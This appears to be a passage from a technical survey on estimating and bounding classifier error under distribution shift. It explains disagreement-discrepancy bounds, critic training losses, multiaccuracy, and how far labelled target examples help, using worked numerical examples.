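Let h be the model, S the source and T the target. Write ε_S(h, h′) for the share of source inputs to which two classifiers h and h′ give different labels, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same share in the target. The disagreement discrepancy is

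Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

Suppose that one function y* gives the correct label for every input in both domains. The model's error rate is then its rate of disagreement with y*, so

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*).

This identity only restates the target error as the source error plus the rise. Labelled source data give the first term, but the second is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a second classifier, the critic c, which they train to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, or Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, c). It follows that

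ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h, c) − ε_S(h, c).

For example, if the model errs on 8% of source inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 35% of target inputs, the bound is 8% + 35% − 3% = 40%.

The analyst estimates these three terms from examples that played no part in training the critic. Each of the n_S source examples adds 1/n_S to the estimate if the model is wrong and the critic agrees with it, subtracts 1/n_S if the model is right and the critic disagrees, and otherwise adds nothing. Each of the n_T target examples adds 1/n_T if the two classifiers disagree. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

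ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, c) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)),

where the hats mark estimates. The 4 appears because a source example's contribution has twice the range of a target example's, and the inequality squares the ranges. With 5,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the margin is √(5 × 4.605/10,000) ≈ 0.048, which raises the bound from 0.40 to about 0.45.

The result applies only to the domain that supplied the unlabelled examples. A second hospital would need its own sample and its own critic.

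Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics that take as input either the network's features (its representation of each example) or its logits (the scores it gives each class). They train critics from several starting points and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. This tends to exaggerate the discrepancy, but that only makes an upper bound more conservative.

### Is the assumption plausible?

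Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound, because Δ(h, y*) is the rise in error and they assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large. The theorem is still useful because it turns a question about an unknown error rate into one about how complicated the true labels are. If some critic could reproduce y* exactly, and training always found the critic with the largest discrepancy, the assumption would hold. Linear critics cannot reproduce every labelling, but Rosenfeld and Garg cite experiments in which linear classifiers on a network's features could do well even under large shifts.

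They also argue that the true labels are never the worst case, because the true labels don't depend on the model, whereas the critic is trained against it. Fully adversarial labels would give 0% accuracy on the target, which they say never happens in practice. This makes it plausible that even a simple critic could be worse for the model than the true labels. But labels can be far from the worst possible and still be worse for the model than any linear critic.

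The bound can fail badly, as the colour rule from the earlier example shows. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of source images and 10% of target images. Colour and shape then indicate the same label in 70% of source images and 30% of target images. The most damaging critic predicts from shape, so it disagrees with the colour rule on 30% of the source and 70% of the target. The bound is the rule's source error of 0.10 plus the 0.40 increase in disagreement, which gives 0.50, but the rule's true error rate on the target is 0.90.

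No other critic has a larger discrepancy, and more data would not help. The bound fails because P(y|x) changes between the domains, so no single rule describes the labels in both. The unlabelled images show that colour and shape now conflict more often, but not which one has become misleading.

### Older divergence bounds

Researchers have been deriving bounds from unlabelled target data since 2006. The simplest bounds use the H-divergence, which measures how well the classifiers in a class H can tell source inputs from target inputs. If a new camera tints every target image, a classifier can separate the source images from the target images perfectly, so the bound is useless even if the tint never affects a prediction.

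A later measure, the HΔH-divergence, looks at disagreement between pairs of classifiers. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, state a standard bound of this kind, which implies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + sup |ε_T(f, g) − ε_S(f, g)| + λ,

where the supremum is over all pairs f and g in H. The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

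Rosenfeld and Garg object that maximising over all pairs is intractable and usually gives a vacuous bound. The bound also covers every classifier in H, although the user wants to know about only one. Amoukou and colleagues illustrate the problem with numerical inputs and classifiers that predict 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it. Half the source inputs are at −1 and half at 1, while the target inputs are at −2 and 2. Classifiers with cut-offs of −1.5 and 1.5 disagree on every source input and agree on every target input, so the supremum is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

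Now suppose the model's cut-off is 0. A critic from the same class that disagrees with the model about the input at 2 must also disagree about the input at 1, and the same is true on the negative side. The largest disagreement discrepancy is therefore zero, and Rosenfeld and Garg's bound equals the source error.

One advantage of the older bounds is that λ allows for labels that differ between domains. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) adds the same term to the disagreement bound and lets y* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. In the colour example this is the shape rule, with λ = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The bound rises from 0.50 to 1.00, which makes it valid but useless. Computing λ requires target labels, so in their experiments Mishra and Liu follow Rosenfeld and Garg in assuming that the same function labels both domains and that λ is zero.

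### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on eleven image datasets. The shifts included new hospitals in a collection of tumour images, later years of satellite photographs, and drawings in place of photographs. They compared it with four methods that estimate target accuracy from the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label:

- Average confidence (AC) takes the mean confidence on target examples as the accuracy.
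- Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence between source and target.
- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the confidence level that a share of source examples equal to the source accuracy exceeds. It then reports the share of target examples above that level.
- Confidence optimal transport (COT) measures how far the model's target outputs are from the labels in the source.

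In the table, a method's figure "held" if the true error rate was no higher. The gaps are average distances from the true error rate, in percentage points. Domain-adversarial training, a way of making features look alike in both domains, has separate columns.

| Method | Held, ordinary training | Gap | Held, domain-adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10% | 10.9 | 3% | 10.9 |
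| DoC | 17% | 10.6 | 2% | 10.8 |
| ATC | 29% | 6.7 | 13% | 8.5 |
| COT | 26% | 7.0 | 17% | 8.1 |
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on logits | 99% | 14.9 | 75% | 9.5 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling margin | 76% | 8.9 | 43% | 6.4 |

The four estimators underestimated the error in at least 71% of cases, whereas an unbiased estimator would do so about half the time. The estimates also became more optimistic as the true accuracy fell. With ordinary training, the critic on logits failed about as often as the chosen δ of 1% allows, but its bound was typically 15 points too high.

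Part of this advantage comes from being cautious. Rosenfeld and Garg also added a constant to each estimator's estimated error, chosen on the other datasets to reach a desired success rate. With a target of 95%, the padded ATC estimate held in 94% of cases and had the same average gap as the critic on logits. But when it failed, it understated the error by almost nine points on average.

The benchmarks have target labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg could also check afterwards whether the assumption held. Among shifts with at least 500 target examples, they confirmed it with near certainty in 56% of cases for critics on features and 26% for critics on logits. They never found significant evidence against it. These results support the assumption for shifts like those in the benchmarks. It could still fail at a hospital whose equipment changes the meaning of the images.

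Domain-adversarial training causes failures for a reason that Rosenfeld and Garg predicted. Any critic can be used to detect the target domain by guessing "target" when it disagrees with the model and "source" when it agrees. With equal numbers of examples from each domain, a critic with discrepancy Δ gives the right guess in a fraction (1 + Δ)/2 of cases, or 66% in the worked example. Domain-adversarial training changes the features until such detectors fail, which can hide the model's errors without reducing them. If no detector can exceed 55% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.10, even if the model's error has risen by 0.30.

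### Why a weak critic makes the bound too low

A failed search still gives a valid lower bound on worst-case risk, but here the analyst uses the search to compute an upper bound, so a failure can make the bound invalid. Suppose the best critic has a discrepancy of 0.32, as in the worked example, but training finds one with only 0.12. The reported bound is then 0.20 instead of 0.40. If the true error rate is 0.30, the reported bound is wrong, even though it looks more precise than the correct one.

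For this reason, it is hard to tell whether a tighter bound is an improvement. Mishra and Liu obtain tighter bounds by making the critic less hostile where the domains overlap. An input that is common in both domains pulls the critic in two directions, since the source examples reward agreement and the target examples reward disagreement. They found that this conflict made critics disagree with the model more than necessary, even on source data. Their method, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD), reduces the conflict in three steps:

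1. Train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs.
2. Use it to estimate the probability that each target example comes from the target.
3. Train the critic as before, but multiply each target example's disagreement loss by that probability.

Target examples that look like source examples then have less influence. Mishra and Liu justify this by also assuming that, in the region of overlap, the model's errors contribute no more to its target error than to its source error.

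This can be false even if P(y|x) never changes. Suppose a model errs on 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, and older patients make up 20% of the source hospital's patients and 30% of the target hospital's. Both groups are common in both hospitals, but the error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.125. The original method would find a critic that disagrees with the model about every older patient, which gives a bound of 0.20. With an accurate domain classifier trained on equal numbers from each hospital, ODD gives older patients in the target a weight of 0.6. Disagreeing about them then counts for 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, less than the 0.20 for agreeing about them in the source, so the critic agrees with the model everywhere. The bound before adding the sampling margin is therefore 0.10, below the target error of 0.125.

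Mishra and Liu tested ODD on ten of the image datasets and a collection of online comments. For critics on logits and ordinary training, the average gap fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. At δ = 0.01, at least about 99% should be valid. ODD therefore estimates accuracy better than the original method, but its bounds are less reliable.

### Losses that train the wrong critic

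The loss used to train a critic can also make it too weak. The disagreement rate changes in jumps, so gradient methods need a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that two common substitutes are inconsistent when there are more than two classes, meaning that minimising them may not maximise the discrepancy even with unlimited data and a critic of unlimited flexibility. One substitute is Rosenfeld and Garg's, and the other comes from Tom Ginsberg and co-authors' 2023 method for detecting harmful shifts.

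Disagreeing with the model on an input raises the discrepancy whenever that input is more common in the target than in the source. With ten classes, however, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss leads the critic to disagree only when the input is more than 1.8 times as common in the target. This is because the loss compares the score of the model's label with the average score of all the other classes, although the critic needs only one of them to score higher in order to disagree. For inputs that are between 1 and 1.8 times as common in the target, the critic therefore agrees when it should disagree, and the bound is too low.

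Marchant and colleagues propose a different disagreement loss, −ln(1 − q), where q is the probability that the critic gives to the model's label. This loss does not depend on how the critic divides the remaining probability among the other labels. Their proof that it is consistent for any number of classes, when combined with the usual loss on source examples, has a gap. At r = 1.5, the combined loss is lowest when q = 0.4. If the critic spreads the other 0.6 evenly over nine classes, the model's label is still its first choice, so the critic agrees with the model when it should disagree. The proof does not cover this case because it relies on the critic's first choice always having a probability above one half. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever q is below one half, and taking its most probable other label as its prediction, fixes the problem.

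The new loss nevertheless worked better in practice. Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. For models with domain-adversarial training, the number of failed bounds fell from 13 to 6.

In a second experiment, they altered some of the target images to widen the gap between the true error and the bound. The table gives some of the results from single runs, with the bound that each loss produced:

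| Target data | True error | Ginsberg's loss | Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with coarse pixels | 32.0% | 28.1% | 47.9% | 76.9% |
| Unfamiliar subtypes of 13 object classes | 46.5% | 34.7% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 47.1% | 55.3% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
| New camera traps in iWildCam | 26.5% | 82.2% | 100% | 100% |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs, half of them attacked | 35.7% | 15.4% | 20.2% | 28.5% |

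The second row shows that the new loss does not always find the most damaging critic. For the camera traps, two of the bounds are valid but useless. In the last row, all three bounds are too low. Rosenfeld and Garg's argument that real-world labels are not chosen to defeat a model does not apply when a person alters the inputs for that purpose.

### Multiaccuracy

A better critic tightens or corrects the discrepancy term, but the general bound also contains the model's source error and λ. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) shows that training the model differently can remove the separate source-error term. Removing it matters when no classifier fits the source well, because λ already includes the source error of the best joint classifier.

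For a model h and a class F of classifiers, the shift multiaccuracy error is

SMAE(h) = sup over f in F of { ε_T(h, f) − ε_S(f) },

where ε_S(f) is the error rate of f on the source. A low value means that the model disagrees with each f on the target only about as often as f is wrong on the source. Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to estimate it.

The bound follows in two steps. Let f* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. Whenever h is wrong on a target example, either f* is wrong too or h disagrees with f*, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(f*) + ε_T(h, f*). By the definition of SMAE, the last term is at most ε_S(f*) + SMAE(h). Since ε_T(f*) + ε_S(f*) = λ,

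ε_T(h) ≤ SMAE(h) + λ.

To make SMAE small, the learner first minimises the ordinary multiaccuracy error, which uses source inputs instead of target inputs. Existing algorithms can bring this error close to zero, though the resulting predictor may have to be random. SMAE is then at most slightly above the disagreement discrepancy, where the critic ranges over F.

In the colour example, one such predictor picks each label with the probability that label has in the source among images of the same colour and shape. Its source error is 0.16, higher than the colour rule's 0.10. But its SMAE is 0.29 and λ is 0.50, so its target error is at most 0.79, whereas the general disagreement bound for the colour rule is 1.00. The predictor's true target error is 0.73. Most of the 0.79 bound comes from λ, and calculating λ requires target labels.

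Stavropoulos's results are theoretical and concern learners that may refuse to produce a model when they detect a shift. If the domains are identical and the best classifier has an error rate of 5%, the earlier standard guarantee for such learners allows an error rate of up to 15%, while the new one allows up to 10%. An analyst still has to search for the supremum over f, and will again report too low a bound if the search misses the most damaging f.

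### Estimates without a bound

Many users want a single accuracy estimate rather than a cautious bound. A model's raw confidence is usually too high, so most estimation methods calibrate it on labelled source data. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that a single correction for all classes works badly when some classes are rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately and combines several confidence scores. Compared with earlier methods over 6,572 test settings, it reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks and by more than half in segmentation. But the calibration is still fitted to the source data, and MOVAL gives no bound on its error in a new domain.

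Reweighting is another common approach. Amoukou and colleagues reweight labelled source examples to match chosen statistics of the target inputs, then measure the model's error on the reweighted data. With well-chosen statistics, this can reduce the divergence term to zero, but Stavropoulos warns that it can also increase λ. Suppose we reweight the source images in the colour example until colour and shape agree in only 30% of them, as in the target. The colour rule's estimated error is then 0.19, while its true error is 0.90. The divergence is now zero, but λ has risen from 0.50 to 0.79.

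An estimator can therefore match the target's inputs perfectly and still be wrong about the labels. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because a fault in the database replaces some activity counts with zeros, which has no effect on what customers do. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1-score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. The table gives the average size of the error in each estimate:

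| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, assumes that the relationship between recorded activity and leaving is stable. Optimal transport pairs each new record with a labelled old one and assumes that the shift changed the records but not the outcomes. Each method was accurate when its assumption matched the cause of the shift. When both causes were present, the best estimate came from assuming no change at all. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the data pipeline, for example by recording when a database join fails, because the unlabelled records alone do not show what caused the shift.

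## How much do labelled examples from the target domain help?

A new hospital needs labelled records to detect whether the link between symptoms and diagnosis has changed there. It can use them to measure the risk of an existing model, or to train or choose a better one. Measuring risk takes few labels. With 400 randomly chosen records, the Hoeffding margin is 0.061, regardless of the model's complexity or how much the hospital differs from the sources. Training or choosing a model can take far more labels, depending on what the developer knows about how the domains are related.

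### Measuring a model and explaining its errors

A measured error rate can show that a model does worse at a new site, but not why. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, derive a bound that attributes part of the rise in risk to changes in the inputs and part to changes in the labels given the inputs. Earlier bounds compared P(y|x) in the two domains at the same input, which doesn't work for inputs found in only one domain. Chen and Xia instead pair target examples with nearby source examples. They choose the pairing that minimises the average distance between inputs plus a small penalty, which makes the best pairing unique.

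Let D_X be the average distance between paired inputs, including the penalty, and D_Y the average distance between the label distributions at those inputs. For a model h, a source S and a target T,

R(h; T) ≤ R(h; S) + L_h L′ D_X + L D_Y.

L_h limits how fast the model's output can change with its input. L′ limits how fast the loss can change with the output, and L limits how fast it can change with the label. The bound holds because these constants, together with the differences in input and label, limit how much a target example's loss can exceed its partner's.

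Suppose a model predicts recovery time in days and the loss is the absolute error, so L and L′ are both 1. Suppose also that the source error is 2 days, L_h is 3, the paired inputs are 0.5 apart, and the paired label distributions differ by 1 day. The target error is then at most 2 + (3 × 0.5) + 1 = 4.5 days.

The two parts do not correspond exactly to covariate and concept shift as usually defined. Suppose every source input is 0, every target input is 1, and the label always equals the input. The rule linking input and label is the same in both domains, so there is no concept shift, but D_X and D_Y are both 1. A model that has learnt this rule perfectly has a true risk of 0, but the bound is 2.

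Both terms are also hard to estimate. In high dimensions, two samples from the same distribution can look far apart. Chen and Xia therefore split each domain's sample in half, measure the distance between the halves, and use it to correct the estimated distance between domains. The corrected estimate can fall below the true distance, so the computed bound is not guaranteed to hold. Chen and Xia prove that the estimate converges, but only for samples above a size that they do not specify.

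Their estimate of D_Y is too high when labels are noisy, because it compares single labels instead of distributions. Suppose shape is the only input and matches the label in 75% of cases in both domains. There is no distribution shift, but two examples with the same shape have different labels in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of cases. The estimated D_Y is therefore about 0.375 instead of 0, and the bound for the shape rule is about 0.625, although its true risk is 0.25.

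Chen and Xia tested the bound on data from a public competition to predict how well mutated enzymes withstand heat. The data cover about 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families, and each family counts as a domain. They trained a small neural network on the largest family, using 20 features, and calculated its error and the bound for each of the other 179. They report that the errors generally lay just below the bounds, but do not say how many errors exceeded their bounds or how large the average gap was.

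The test is better evidence that the bound can be tight than that it is reliable. If the analyst computes the bound and the measured error from the same examples, using the uncorrected distance, the bound cannot be lower than the measured error, because the inequality holds for the samples themselves, whatever the true distributions are. Only the correction for high dimensions or an error in L_h could put the bound below the measured error.

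An analyst who has the labels to compute this bound can also measure the model's target error directly, with a simple margin for sampling error, so the bound is more useful for diagnosing the shift. A large D_X is a reason to collect source data closer to the target's inputs, while a large D_Y with a small D_X suggests that the labels themselves have changed. Because distances between raw inputs do not depend on the model, the same two estimates apply to any model with a known L_h and source error.

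### Competing with the worst surviving hypothesis

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues study whether a few labels from the new hospital can replace many source records when an adversary may choose all the domains, including the target. Because the target can be anything, they use the relative guarantee introduced earlier.

The learner has k source domains and a class F of yes-or-no classifiers with VC dimension d. Some classifier in F has a risk of at most α on every source. The strict benchmark consists of all the classifiers in F whose risk is at most β on every source, where β is larger than α. With probability 1 − δ, the learner must produce a model f̂ that satisfies

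R(f̂; T) ≤ max R(f; T) + ε, with the maximum over all f in the benchmark,

for every target T. Each source eliminates the classifiers that do badly on it, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the worst survivor.

In the example with colour and shape, suppose F contains only those two rules and β is 0.30. Colour agreement is 0.9 and 0.8 in the two sources, so both rules remain candidates. On a target where colour agreement is 0.1, the guarantee allows a risk of 0.90, the risk of the colour rule. A third source with colour agreement of 0.6 would rule out the colour rule, and the guarantee would drop to the shape rule's risk plus ε.

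The relaxed benchmark also includes classifiers that exceed β on at most a share γ of the sources. It suits a developer who thinks a few sources may be anomalous and success on 99% of sources is still good evidence. But it is larger, so its worst member may do worse on the target. If γ were one third, the colour rule could exceed β on one of the three sources and still be included, and the guarantee would return to 0.90.

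### Why the number of sources drops out

For the hardest classes of a given VC dimension, Dwork and colleagues find the number of labelled source examples that the learner needs, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

| Benchmark | Source examples needed |
|---|---|
| Strict | β/(β − α)² × k(d + ln(1/δ)) |
| Relaxed | β/(β − α)² × (d + ln(1/δ))/γ |

Suppose there are 1,000 hospitals, d is 100, α is 0.05, β is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the strict benchmark requires about 4.1 million records. With γ = 0.01, the relaxed benchmark requires about 410,000. With 10,000 hospitals, the strict figure rises to about 41 million and the relaxed one stays the same.

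A simplified version of their hardest case shows where the factor k comes from. Suppose each classifier diagnoses a disease from a single laboratory test. At each hospital, M of the tests are slightly too inaccurate to meet the limit β, with different ones at each hospital. Only one test is reliable everywhere. At the target hospital, this test gives the correct diagnosis, and every other test is no better than tossing a coin. The learner can use a hospital's records to rule out only that hospital's M inaccurate tests, so it needs enough records from every hospital to find the reliable one.

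Under the relaxed benchmark, a classifier has to go only if it fails at more than a share γ of the hospitals. A randomly chosen hospital then exposes it with a probability above γ, so the number of random hospitals needed depends on 1/γ instead of k. One of Dwork and colleagues' two learners works this way:

1. Pick a source at random and draw a small batch of labelled examples from it.
2. For each classifier in F, record a failure if its error rate on the batch exceeds (α + β)/2.
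3. Repeat with new random sources, and return the classifier with the fewest failures.

The other learner checks every group of sources just large enough to disqualify a classifier, and keeps a classifier whose average error is low on each of these groups. This learner needs fewer examples in some cases.

The relaxed benchmark requires less data because its guarantee is weaker. In the example with laboratory tests, each unreliable test fails at only one hospital. If the benchmark allows one failure, it includes every test, and the learner may do no better than chance at the target hospital.

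The strict requirement also differs from finding a model that does well on k known domains, which takes only about k + d examples, ignoring the other factors. Methods for that problem can combine several classifiers by majority vote, and the combination may lie outside F, so the benchmark does not bound its risk on a new domain. If every majority vote of classifiers in F is also in F, and β is more than twice α, meeting the strict benchmark also takes only about k + d examples.

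When the sources are random draws from a population of domains, the relaxed benchmark gives an absolute guarantee for most new domains. The number of source domains needed still depends on the domain shattering dimension, but the total number of labels no longer grows with the number of domains. To keep the share of bad domains near 5%, a learner can set γ to about 0.05 and collect a total number of labels proportional to d/0.05. The earlier method in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* needed a number of labels proportional to d from every source.

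### Why a few target labels don't save source data

Dwork and colleagues then give the learner m labelled target examples before it decides which sources to sample. They prove that, for the hardest classes, the source requirement stays the same up to a constant factor unless m is at least of the order of

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

With that many target labels, the learner can train on the target alone. In the worst case, then, target labels do little to reduce the need for source data until there are enough of them to replace it entirely. If d is 100 and both ε and δ are 0.05, the threshold is about 41,000 labels, ignoring constants.

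The proof uses a noisy target. In the example with laboratory tests, the reliable test now matches the target's labels with probability only 1/2 + 4ε, which is 70% when ε is 0.05. The other tests still match half the time. Each target label gives information proportional to ε² about which test is reliable, and the learner needs information proportional to ln M to distinguish this test from the M bad ones at each hospital.

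If the target labels provide half of what is needed, each hospital's records must provide the other half, because records from elsewhere do not help with that hospital's M tests. The total is still proportional to k.

If every classifier in the benchmark is perfect on the target, the threshold falls to the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, or about 2,100 labels with the same figures. A single mistake on a target example then rules out a classifier. The proof uses a target where most patients have the same results on every test, to make labels as uninformative as possible, so only a few patients help tell the tests apart.

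A sample of 400 labels is well below both thresholds, but it is enough to measure the finished model's risk. The theorem also does not rule out a constant-factor reduction, such as needing half as many source records, which could matter a great deal to the people collecting them.

### Choosing between models trained on the sources

The theorem is about saving source data, but many developers have plenty of source data and few target labels. They can train several models on the source data and use the target labels to choose between them. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* analyses this approach for linear regression with squared error. Each candidate model uses a different subset of the inputs, and causal knowledge helps decide which subsets to try.

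The paper gives an example with four inputs, in which the first two cause the label and the other two are symptoms of it:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + U, X₃ = Y + U₃ and X₄ = Y + U₄.

Each noise term has a variance of 1. In the target, the averages of both causes and the mechanism for the first symptom, X₃, shift by t, while the mechanism for X₄ stays the same. With unlimited source data, the candidates have the following target risks:

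| Shift t | All four inputs | Causes and stable symptom | Causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The full model gives X₃ a weight of 1/3, so the shift adds t²/9 to its risk. It is the best candidate until t reaches about 1.22.

Choosing a model to guard against every possible target can increase the risk on the actual target. If either symptom could shift by any amount, every linear model that used a symptom would have unbounded worst-case risk, so the cautious choice would be to use only the causes. But if nothing has shifted at the new hospital, using only the causes triples the risk, from 0.33 to 1.00.

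Choosing the candidate with the lowest measured target error is reliable only if the gap in true risk between the best candidate and the others is at least of the order of 1/√n, for n target labels. The paper's own procedure works with gaps of the order of 1/n. With 100 labels, these are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants and the number of candidates. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Split the target examples in half, and train a model on the first half alone.
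2. Discard any source-trained candidate whose predictions are too far from this model's. If none remain, return the target-only model.
3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into one predictor that does nearly as well as the best of them.
4. Discard candidates whose predictions are too far from the combined predictor's, and repeat step 3 until the set stops shrinking.
5. Return the combined predictor, or the nearest candidate if the last round would discard them all.

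Step 2 guards against negative transfer, where using source data gives a worse model than training on the target alone. The final model's excess risk is at most the smaller of two quantities. The first, like the excess risk of the target-only model, is proportional to d/n, where d is now the number of inputs. The second is the sum of the best candidate's excess risk, the gap between that candidate and any worse ones that the labels cannot rule out, and an error due to limited source data.

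The theorem holds even if the causal knowledge is wrong. If every candidate is poor, the first quantity still limits the risk. The theorem requires bounded data, limited covariate shift and a minimum number of target labels that grows slightly faster than d. Above that minimum, the number of labels needed depends on the gaps between candidates, not on how low a risk the developer wants. Training on the target data alone takes about d/ε labels to reach an excess risk of ε.

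No method can remove the dependence on the gap Δ between two candidates' risks. Even with unlimited source data, every method that has fewer than about 1/Δ target labels will, on some problems, have an excess risk of at least Δ/8 with a probability that does not shrink to zero.

Simulations of the example show the effect of the gap. With four or eight target labels, the procedure followed the full model when the shift was small and switched to the model with the stable symptom when the shift was large. At medium shifts, four labels were too few to eliminate the unstable candidates, and the risk rose above 0.50. This rise was generally larger when the list of candidates was longer, and using eight labels reduced it considerably.

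A few target labels can also resolve questions that data from several sources cannot. If only the average of X₁ differs between two sources, comparing them cannot show which symptom will be stable in the target. In that case, invariant causal prediction keeps only X₁, while invariant risk minimisation and group DRO arrive at the full model. The risks of both models grow without limit as t increases. The procedure can instead keep every subset that includes X₁ as a candidate and use the target labels to choose among them. A larger shift makes the unstable candidates easier to reject, but it does not help to choose between the two stable ones, whose risks always differ by 0.50.

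### Reusing mechanisms in a new arrangement

Selecting inputs fails if no subset of them has the same relationship with the label in both domains. In *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that source data may still help if the target has the same mechanisms in a different arrangement. In their simplest example, the inputs and the label are digits from 0 to 9. The label is X₁ − X₂ in the source and X₃ − X₂ in the target, both modulo 10, with a random error in 9% of cases.

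A developer who knows which inputs matter in each domain can learn subtraction from the source and apply it to X₃ and X₂ in the target, with no target labels. Otherwise, the developer can try every ordered choice of inputs in each domain, train on the matched data, and add models trained only on the target. This gives at most 98 candidates, and the developer can use held-out target labels to select the best. If the digits are evenly spread, the correct source-built candidate is right 91% of the time and those that match the wrong inputs are right at most about 20% of the time, so a handful of labels is enough to tell them apart.

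Jalaldoust and Bareinboim extend this to targets that chain several source mechanisms together, which they call a circuit. Their selection procedure, circuit-AD, adds an error of the order of

√(T³ ln T / n),

where T is the number of variables in the target circuit, including the inputs. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly with the cube of the circuit's size. One of their examples is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the source offers maximum, minimum and subtraction, the circuit size is about three times the number of possible values, or 3,000 for 1,000 values. If the source also offers the remainder after division, the size falls to 30. Both sets of mechanisms can do the calculation, but only the second allows fast adaptation.

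In simulations with randomly generated circuits, circuit-AD needed about five target examples to match a version given the true structure, when those examples included the intermediate steps. In a different set of shorter circuits without intermediate steps, it needed about 15. When the target's last step was a multiplication that the source lacked, circuit-AD did about as well as training on the target alone.

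For the greatest common divisor of two digits, circuit-AD matched the informed version after about 20 examples from the target domain. Training on the target domain alone was still slightly worse after 1,000 examples. Each of the 20 examples recorded every step of the calculation, which gave much more information than a single label and is a level of detail that hospital records rarely include.

The theory also assumes discrete variables and no hidden common causes. The exact search becomes impractical for large circuits, and a faster gradient-based version had noticeably higher losses in the tests where transfer was possible.

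### When a handful of labels pays off

These successes are consistent with Dwork and colleagues' theorem because the theorem is about a learner that lacks source data, and the few-shot methods start with plenty. In the example with laboratory tests, unlimited source records would be enough to identify the reliable test without any target labels.

Dwork and colleagues also have a different goal. They require the learner only to match the worst surviving rule, so their guarantee doesn't reflect the benefit of using target labels to find a better one. In the example with colour and shape, both rules survive the original two sources, however many records those sources supply. On a target with a colour agreement of 0.1, choosing colour satisfies the guarantee with a risk of 0.90. But on five labelled target examples, shape would make fewer errors than colour with a probability of about 98%, and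 choosing shape reduces the risk to 0.25.

Causal knowledge helps by supplying a short list of candidates that probably includes a good one. The lower bound on source data applies to the hardest classes, where the sources must eliminate a huge number of classifiers. Without causal knowledge, the list may have to include every subset of inputs. In a test on gene activity, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* had to use all 512 subsets of nine genes because none passed the test for invariance across sources. The logarithm of the number of subsets is proportional to the number of inputs, so the advantage over training on the target alone can disappear unless the first labels eliminate most of the list.

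A handful of labels is therefore useful when source data are plentiful and the candidates include a good model that clearly beats the others on this target. When two models have similar risks on the target, the labels help less, but a wrong choice also does less harm. For example, if colour agreement at the new site is 0.7, the risks are 0.30 for colour and 0.25 for shape. It takes about 430 labels to identify shape as the better rule with 95% confidence, but choosing colour by mistake adds only 0.05 to the risk.

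A hospital that also wants to measure the chosen model's risk should set some labels aside for that. Setting aside half of 400 labels widens the margin to 0.087, but this increase is small compared with the benefit if the choice of model reduces the risk from 0.90 to 0.25.

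## How are the bounds used as stress tests?

A hospital group planning to expand has no records from its future sites, so it cannot measure a model's risk there. It can instead run a stress test, which evaluates the model under conditions chosen to expose failure.

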